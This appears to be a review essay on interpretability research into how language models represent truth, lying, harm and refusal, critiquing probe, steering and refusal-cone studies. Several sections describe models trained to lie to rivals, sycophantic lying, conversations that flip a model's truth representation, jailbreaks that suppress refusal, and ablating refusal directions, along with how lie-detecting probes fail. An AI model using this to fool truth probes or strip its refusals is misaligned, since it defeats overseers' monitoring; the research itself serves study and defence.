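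The direction also changes with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe directions were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements through much of the network. Differently worded instructions gave directions similar to one another. Replacing the prompt's final colon with a full stop didn't remove the effect in the layers where truth directions emerge. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore miss part of what a model represents when a user asks it to check a claim.

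### Is truth more compact when the model knows the facts?

For his main result, Vicidomini used only affirmative sentences and compared a full linear probe with a single axis, the direction along which activations differ most between the sentences in his matched pairs. He tested both on facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B demonstrably gets right, then on CounterFact, a collection of more obscure facts with false alternatives, and finally on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

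| Statements | Pairs | One axis (AUROC) | Full probe (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini's numbers don't, I think, support the conclusion that truth is close to one-dimensional where the model knows the facts and more spread out where it doesn't. If that conclusion were right, it would explain why truth looks compact in some studies and diffuse in others.

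The AUROC gap between the full probe and the axis is only 0.011 larger on CounterFact than on the known facts, while Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. With 45 pairs, the error would normally be larger. AUROC also has a ceiling of 1, which compresses differences between high scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert each AUROC into the number of standard deviations between the average true and average false statement. On well-known facts, the axis gives 2.2 and the full probe 3.2, so the axis captures about 67% of the probe's separation. On CounterFact, they give 1.15 and 1.49, or about 77%. By this measure, truth is slightly more concentrated on the axis when the model knows less about the facts.

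The comparison across models doesn't help the claim either. Vicidomini measured 14 models and reports that within each family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. That holds for the two Llama models, but not for several others:

- The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b knew slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%), yet its gap was 0.007 against 0.098.
- The larger Granite model knew more than the smaller one (34% against 26%), but its gap was 0.150 against 0.144.
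- Qwen2.5-1.5B knew more than Qwen2.5-0.5B (32% against 28%), with a gap of 0.062 against 0.057.

Across all 14 models, the correlation between known facts and the gap is about −0.08, but this figure is rough because model families complete sentences differently. All the models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, and one person did all the work, so a replication on larger models would be valuable.

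The comparison with a full linear probe is also hard to interpret, because the probe reads the activation along one direction too. It can beat the axis because it finds truth-related information elsewhere or because it tilts away from noise unrelated to truth, and the gap doesn't show which. Adding the second-largest direction of difference to a classifier that used only the largest barely changed the results, which went from 0.938 to 0.931 on well-known facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact.

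The mixed set gives a firmer result. The full probe did almost as well there as on CounterFact alone, but the axis fell from 0.792 to 0.638 and captured only about 35% of the probe's separation. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain this drop, because it should have lowered the probe's score too. More likely, the direction of largest difference varies with the material, so a single axis fits the mixture badly.

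Knowing the facts may not be enough. Poulis and colleagues wrote harder statements from the same city facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. With two cities, the model can check each one separately without counting. Both versions require the same kind of knowledge, so the difference probably comes from having to combine the facts. However, the five-city statements are also longer, and the experiment could not rule out length as a cause.

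### Why a truth direction forms

The text that language models learn to predict doesn't come with labels marking sentences as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a truth direction forms because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

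They built a small version of this situation. Each training example contains two facts, such as France's capital followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random picks from a long list. If ρ is one half, a model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first was true must give the correct second answer a probability of about one half and spread the rest over the list. A model that tracks truth can give the correct answer almost all the probability after a true first fact, and spread the probability over the whole list after a false one. In both cases it gives the answer that comes next twice the probability that the first model does, which lowers prediction loss by one bit per example. For any ρ, the reduction approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) as the list grows. A truth direction still formed at ρ = 0.99,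 where the reduction is only 0.08 bits.

The simplest model that learned this has one layer. Its attention step combines information from the subject and the answer. The learned weights turn "France" into roughly "Paris minus France" and "Paris" into "France minus Paris", so the two cancel out when the statement is true. If the sentence gives Rome as the capital of France, "Rome" becomes "Italy minus Rome", and four terms remain.

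The model then rescales the vector to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation. Suppose the vector contains two fixed parts of size 1, one of which marks the position in the sentence, and each leftover term also has size 1. The vector's length is √2 for a true pair and √6 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the position marker has size 0.71 for a true pair and 0.41 for a false one, so a linear probe can separate the two cases with a threshold. Rescaling also makes the model more confident after a true statement, because it shrinks the shorter vector less. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the answer token in this model.

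With all its parameters trainable and 99% of training examples true, the model learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted the correct second answer even after a false first one. A linear truth signal appeared quite suddenly, but only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the memorised answer after a false first answer.

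In a real model, Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual question, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the difference-in-means truth direction tended to raise that probability again. This supports the idea that models use truth to predict what comes next.

The two phases are less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, because the truth signal grew alongside memorisation. After 1,000 steps the model had memorised under 1% of the test facts, and a truth probe did no better than chance. By step 20,000 it had memorised 66% and the probe's AUROC was 0.75, and by the end of training the figures were 88% and 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, so real models probably compute it differently.

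The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled "false", so the clustering may partly reflect articles about things that didn't happen.

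The miniature world also contains no negation. "True" there means that the answer matches the subject, which is the close-association feature, not the general truth direction. The theory explains how a model could learn to represent that Paris and France belong together. To represent that "Paris is not in France" is false, a model must also combine that match with "not", which the one-layer model never has to learn.

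### Would the same process produce a harm direction?

Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism requires both a memory that links subjects to attributes and a correlation between the truth of neighbouring statements. Harm plausibly shows a similar correlation, since abusive posts often sit among other abusive posts, and a message that starts as a scam usually continues as one. A model could therefore lower its prediction loss by tracking whether a text is harmful.

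The first prerequisite is harder to meet for harm than for truth. The model detects a false statement about a capital by comparing the stated answer with a stored one, and the same comparison works for nationalities or currencies. Harmful text has no such stored answer. Instructions for making a weapon may be entirely accurate and contradict nothing the model has stored. The model would have to recognise harm from other cues, such as vocabulary, topic or the writer's apparent purpose, and these differ between a scam and a racial insult.

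In the miniature world, all false answers are equally random, so distinguishing kinds of falsehood doesn't improve the model's predictions. Distinguishing kinds of harmful text helps a lot, because scams and weapon instructions continue with very different words. The prediction objective alone therefore encourages separate representations of each kind of harm more than a representation of what they share.

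But falsehoods in real text also vary. Conspiracy theories, satire and honest mistakes are followed by different kinds of text, so learning to predict text could split a model's representation of truth too. Developers also train models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and giving them all the same response could favour a shared direction that prediction alone would not.

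## Truth across subject areas and in conversation

If a model represents truth with a compact core, it should use the same directions to mark a correct answer in biology as in arithmetic. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded that the directions are not shared. They tested seven sets of questions, three on general knowledge, two on arithmetic, one on biology and one on reading comprehension. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question in its own words, and a second language model marked the answer against the official one. The researchers then trained a linear probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones using the activation at the end of each answer.

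The probes transferred well among the general-knowledge sets, but less well to or from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues limited each probe to a few of the activation's 3,584 coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of their selected coordinates. Later evaluations reviewed in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes transferred weakly to new datasets and that paraphrases and typos could disrupt them.

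The cosines and shared coordinates are weak evidence of separate kinds of truth. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would still be a lot of overlap. And if several coordinates hold the same information, it is more or less arbitrary which one ends up in a sparse probe. The transfer failures are better evidence. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. Even the best weighted sum of the six other probes, fitted with the seventh set's labels, did worse than that probe. Replacing the linear probe with a gated mixture of 16 small neural networks didn't help.

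However, a single linear probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than seven separate ones. This means one direction can track correctness across all these subjects if the training data covers them all, as in the two-subject example.

Some of the transfer failures may have causes other than subject matter. A model that has learned a wrong fact can give a wrong answer without any internal sign that it is wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used maths problems and questions about films to separate whether an answer was correct from whether the model later judged it correct. The direction associated with the model's own judgement kept its sign in all eight tests of transfer between the two domains, while the direction associated with actual correctness often reversed. The signal that carries over between subjects may therefore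 be the model's opinion of its answer.

Difficulty also affects how well a truth probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it separated true from false statements about cities with a mean AUROC of 0.96. The probe did much worse on sums with two operations. Arithmetic may have looked isolated from other subjects in Azizian and colleagues' tests partly because word problems take several steps.

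### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues kept their statements easy and varied the kind of truth. Four sets covered truth by definition (a triangle has three sides), empirical truth (Paris is the capital of France), logical truth (99 is less than 100) and truth within a fiction (Peter Pan can fly). Each of these sets had about 1,200 statements, half of them false. A fifth set, on ethics, paired descriptions of actions with verdicts on whether they were wrong. The probes used Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 33, averaged over the assistant's words.

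Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and the probes transferred well among the five kinds. The probe for definitional truth, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements.

The researchers then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with an added biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured one option. They counted an answer as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, and as honest if the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe couldn't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

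For expectation-inverted lying, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement then counted as a lie because it departed from the user's request.

The probes for the five kinds of truth barely beat chance on either kind of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. But one probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

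Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence of a general truth direction that the narrower probes had missed, but the expectation-inverted labels make this hard to accept as it stands. Those labels mark true statements as lies, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on them. To do well on both kinds of data, the joint probe must rank "Paris is the capital of France" above "Berlin is the capital of France" in an ordinary prompt and below it in the inverted one. It therefore tracks something other than literal truth, closer to whether the model is saying what the conversation calls for.

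The failure on sycophantic lying is a cleaner counterexample. The ordinary truth probes did about as badly when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that each sycophantic answer was also false.

### Why some probes transfer

Ordinary cosines between these probes were near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues therefore compared the probes with another measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. If a and b are the weights of two probes, it is

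cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. If they varied equally and independently in all directions, this would be the ordinary cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. A probe with direction a gives an activation h the score a·h, plus a constant. The variance of those scores is aᵀΣa, and their covariance with the scores from a second probe, with direction b, is aᵀΣb.

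For example, the probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98. The probes have opposite weights on the second coordinate, but it hardly varies, so they give nearly the same scores.

This also explains why the measure tracks how well probes transfer. Let b be a probe trained on the test domain, where it is almost perfect. If a's scores closely follow b's, a sorts the statements almost as well. If the scores are uncorrelated, a does little better than guessing, and if the correlation is negative, it sorts them backwards. Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

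A low ordinary cosine is therefore poor evidence that a model has two notions of truth. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, but it doesn't affect the transfer failures, which they measured directly. The Mahalanobis cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabelled subject, because it needs a probe trained on that subject.

### General, shared and specific directions

A joint probe can succeed even if the model also has directions that track only one kind of truth. To look for such directions, Ying and colleagues ran INLP in two stages, starting with all the datasets together. The first direction they found was general, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark in which the model conceals insider trading. They removed this direction, along with others that only some of the datasets shared. They then ran INLP on each dataset separately, using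 the remaining information, and found directions that were accurate on their own dataset but mostly near chance on the others.

These results show that both types of direction exist, but they don't establish the number of dimensions. The paper's main text lists 14 shared directions removed before the second stage, while its appendix lists more than 20, and INLP also tends to overcount.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence about dimension. The researchers used LEACE to erase one of the five kinds of truth, then retrained all the probes, which could still read the other kinds perfectly. LEACE deletes the line between the average true and average false activations for the erased kind, so the corresponding lines for the other kinds must point in substantially different directions. The readout dimension of truth across these five kinds is therefore greater than one.

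After an erasure, the retrained probes still transferred to some kinds of truth but failed on others. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of which datasets share directions, and it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets. Ethical, definitional and logical truth formed one such group. The fit penalised the total number of directions, so it would have produced a single universal direction if one could explain the data. Truth in this model is spread over partly shared directions rather than a single compact core, a pattern Ying and colleagues call the truthfulness spectrum.

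### Which directions affect the model's answers

The researchers tested steering on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed log P(correct) − log P(wrong). The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, though not all of them helped, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, these changes correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one.

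These effects are small, and most of them are changes in how confident the model was in answers it already favoured. Among the questions where it was most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, the wrong one more than the right one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that a classifier can read this blend but the model doesn't use it to produce answers. They also say the test may have favoured the specific directions. All its questions were factual, as were most of the datasets behind those directions, whereas the general direction also included information about sycophancy.

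The second explanation also better fits the finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than the general one. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments, a direction fitted on city statements and their negations worked better than one fitted on city statements alone, which suggests that generality alone doesn't make a direction worse for steering. A fairer test would also steer answers about fiction, ethics and sycophancy, and include random directions for comparison. Until someone runs that test, we can't conclude that models don't use a general truth direction.

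### Ethical verdicts and sycophantic lies

In these experiments on ethical truth, the user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". A probe trained only on facts can classify fairly well whether the verdict fits the action, so value-laden judgements don't always need a direction separate from the one for factual truth.

But the probe detects whether a claim about wrongness is correct, not whether an action is wrong. The correct verdict is "This is wrong" for some actions and "This is not wrong" for others. To represent either verdict as correct, the model must already have assessed the action, and the experiment doesn't measure how many dimensions that assessment takes. The result shows that truth has a shared component that extends to moral claims, but not that goodness or harm is represented compactly.

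Probes for ordinary truth, by contrast, get worse at detecting sycophantic lies after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which have not had this training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. The science questions are harder than the simple statements used to train the probes, but difficulty alone can't explain why the probes do worse on the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly, so this finding is less secure than the others.

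Ying and colleagues think the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they haven't shown a causal link. If the finding holds up, the number of directions needed to cover truth and deference together depends partly on how developers train a model, and comparing concepts in chat models would give different results from comparing them in base models.

### When the setting changes the expected answer

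The expectation-inverted data showed how a prompt can make the answer a user expects differ from the literally true one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this within single conversations. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A direction fitted on science questions with no preceding conversation cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones.

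Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The direction now ranked wrong answers above right ones. A direction fitted on ethical questions flipped in the same way, so this instability affects concepts involving values as well as those involving truth.

A flipped score doesn't mean that the model has lost track of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival:

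| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In the ally rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained only on allies could have learned either one, and testing it on more ally data wouldn't show which. If it learned the prescribed answer, it will rank every rival case backwards.

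Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time about a secret bit stated in its prompt. When a rival asked for the bit, a final-layer probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still readable, although the probe may have been reading a copy of it from the prompt. The second probe also had more training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a real model may not have.

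Lampinen and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so they included opposite-day prompts in the training data for their main experiments. The direction then had to separate right answers from wrong ones with or without the reversal. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

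In both conversations, Gemma's internal representation still distinguished true from false answers correctly on general science questions, but reversed them on questions about the topic under discussion. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% before the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. The chakra conversation is better evidence than the other one, which involved questions without agreed answers, such as whether a model has subjective experiences.

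The flips seem to depend on the role Gemma is playing. In a scripted argument about consciousness between two models, its scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The flips were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change, so larger models may be more prone to them.

Steering was also unstable. Lampinen and colleagues took a direction that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" in an empty prompt. When they applied it after the chakra conversation, it pushed the model towards "No", but after the consciousness conversation it still pushed the model towards "Yes".

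Some roles, however, change what a model says much more than how it represents truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how strongly the model represented as true statements that are false today but that the figure would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Fine-tuning on in-character answers made the model identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the score for these statements by only 0.05, to 0.43. Prompting alone also changed what the model said far more than its representation of truth. By contrast, fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment raised the score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

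Two differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. A prompt to play Darwin makes the pretence explicit, much like the stories that hardly affected Gemma, whereas the chakra conversation presents strange claims as the model's own earlier statements. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained their probes on plain statements, while Lampinen and colleagues used answers to questions, where the correct answer is usually also the expected one. Neither study varied these factors one at a time on the same model.

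Context can also rotate a truth direction without reversing it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations just before a true answer and just before a false one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the differences with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but they never coincided. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

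These shifts complicate the idea of a fixed core without making truth diffuse. A representation can stay compact even when a fixed probe no longer reads it reliably. For example, if a conversation exactly reversed the truth direction, true and false answers would still differ along the same line, and the readout dimension would still be one, but no fixed probe could work both before and after the reversal.

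The probes that succeeded on both opposite-day and ordinary prompts show that the reversal is only partial. Part of the difference between true and false answers keeps its sign, as the general truth direction does when a sentence contains "not". Another part changes to match the answer the setting requires. Jayabahu makes the same comparison, likening the rival to "not".

A probe trained on two settings may still fail in others. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues made robust to opposite day still flipped in the chakra conversation. Jayabahu took a direction that worked for both allies and rivals when the prompt stated the bit, and applied it to a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In one trained model the AUROC fell to 0.282, although a new probe trained on that version read the bit perfectly.

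## Harm and refusal

Much of the research on how language models represent harm has studied refusal, because refusal is easy to observe. But representing a request as harmful is different from refusing it. A model might refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". It might also represent a request as harmful and comply anyway. Evidence that models represent refusal compactly therefore doesn't show that they represent harm compactly.

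### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Chat templates add a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they formed two reference groups, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which group's activations were closer to those for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

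At the end of the message, the model's representation of a request reflected whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the prompt it reflected whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests at the first position and answered requests at the second. Harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

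Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so researchers can't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the model assess a request instead of carrying it out. They told it that a user wanted to make a cake, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

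The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement, since a push towards refusing would have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, with a bomb in place of the cake, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". Adding the direction seems to push the model towards "No" whatever the request is, so an unchanged "No" about the cake doesn't show that the model's judgement was unaffected. A version of the test in which "No" meant "harmful" would help to settle this. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal.

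Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, provide further evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. A detector based on Qwen2's harm signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. *HARC* describes a training method that couples the harm and refusal directions to make models safer.

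Models can also recognise harmful requests without being able to refuse them. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 small models from four families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version that no longer refuses. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated the two kinds with a mean AUROC of 0.982, and the versions that no longer refuse scored within 0.003 of the chat versions. The test set included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so alarming words can't easily explain the whole result.

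The two abilities also seem to develop at different times, with refusal coming later. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four families, a harm direction from the base model worked almost as well in the chat version. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the base and chat versions of OLMo-3-7B. The chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that the same contrast gave in the base model, so post-training must have created most of it.

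### Many directions for one decision

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified, in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, a direction that can switch refusals on and off. This shows that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions might work too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such alternatives and found whole families of them, which they call concept cones. To build a cone, take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another. The cone contains every vector

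λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, this is a quarter of a plane. For the cone to count as a refusal cone, every direction in it has to pass two tests. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. The λs can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely.

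Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

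A five-dimensional cone doesn't mean that the model needs five dimensions to represent why it should refuse. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with harmful requests at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever x + y is above 1.5. The table shows what happens to a harmless request when we add twice a direction, and to a harmful request when we ablate that direction:

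| Direction | Harmless request after adding | x + y | Harmful request after ablating | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.04 |

In every row, the harmless request ends up above 1.5 and the harmful one below it. The same is true of every other direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. But harmful and harmless requests differ along a single line, and the decision depends on a single number. A cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular pushes that can each change the decision, which can be larger than the number of dimensions the model uses to represent the concept.

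The directions in a cone can also affect one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations pointed less strongly along the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other at any layer. They found several, and ablating more of them together had a larger effect. This is good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal, but those signals may all carry the same information about whether a request is harmful, as x and y do in the example.

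### The same method applied to truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, used this method to look for truth cones, which allows a direct comparison with refusal. They showed models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and restricted the answer to "Yes" or "No". Adding a truth direction had to change the answer to a false statement from "No" to "Yes", and ablating it had to change the answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No". They sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured how often the intervention changed the model's answer:

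| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The three larger models have truth cones of at least five dimensions, the largest size Yu and colleagues tried. All five models were also in the refusal study, which found cones of up to five dimensions. By this measure, truth in plain statements is no more compact than refusal in the larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, truth cones start to fail after two dimensions and refusal cones after four, but the studies scored success differently, so this gap may not be meaningful.

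The comparison doesn't establish that truth and harm are equally compact. A refusal cone contains directions that control a behaviour, and neither study found a cone for harm. Yu and colleagues tried toxicity, which is closer to harm, but they couldn't find the working initial direction that the search requires to generate its training examples. They also failed to find a cone for sentiment, although earlier work suggests that sentiment has a linear representation. The failure with toxicity therefore isn't evidence that value-laden concepts aren't represented compactly.

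The truth cones may not represent truth either. A direction that favours "Yes" could pass both tests, because "Yes" always means that the statement is true. Asking whether a statement is false would separate truth from agreement. The effect doesn't depend on one particular word, since models free to choose their own words sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". But a general tendency to agree would also produce these answers. The refusal direction has the same ambiguity in the cake test.

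Yu and colleagues also infer from the angles between directions that difference in means captures only one facet of truth. In Gemma-2-9B, all but the first direction in each cone had a cosine of a few billionths or less with the difference-in-means direction. Even random directions would rarely be so close to perpendicular, so the search procedure probably forced these right angles. The angles are therefore little evidence of how the model represents truth.

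### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

Wang and colleagues measured how many directions are needed to reliably control two kinds of refusal, a number called the steering dimension. In the first kind, the model declines a harmful request because of its safety training. In the second, the prompt tells the model to refuse everything, so it declines even to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with up to five directions, which they extracted in three ways.

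One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and extra directions added little. All three extraction methods worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, although the methods gave different directions. We would expect this if the model has a refusal cone, since different methods can find different directions within it.

Five directions did not reliably control instructed refusals. In Llama, ablation was ineffective no matter how many directions the researchers used. In Qwen, ablation could change whether the model refused, but it also made many responses incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals.

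Declining to explain fission because of an instruction was harder to control than declining a harmful request, although it requires no judgement about harm. We would expect the opposite if value-laden behaviour needed more dimensions than other behaviour. However, failure with five directions doesn't show that six or more would work. Wang and colleagues extracted the safety directions from the end of a request, but the others from the end of a completed reply. By then the model has already refused or complied, so those directions may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The instruction also stays in the prompt, where the model can still use it after an ablation.

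Other studies also find that models represent refusal in more than one way. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that one direction handles refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and span more dimensions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds that in Gemma-2-9B, the refusal direction for harmful requests is about 75° from the one for questions about the model itself. Ablating each direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found therefore covers refusals of harmful requests and shouldn't be treated as a direction for refusal in general.

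### Why a simple switch doesn't imply a simple concept

Refusal is close to a yes/no decision. The model has to reduce its reasons, however complicated, to a choice about how to begin its reply, and a direction that tracks this choice can control whether it refuses. If developers trained a model to decline every request that mentions an elephant, it would probably also develop a simple refusal direction, but we couldn't infer from that how many dimensions the model uses to represent elephants.

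Refusal also seems compact because of where researchers usually measure it. Reblitz-Richardson found that, at the token where the model commits to a reply, activations effectively vary in between 8 and 15 dimensions in four models. At tokens within the text, the number was above 33 in the three models with a reported figure. Many concepts might look compact where activations vary in so few dimensions, so a fair comparison would measure truth and harm at the same kind of token as refusal.

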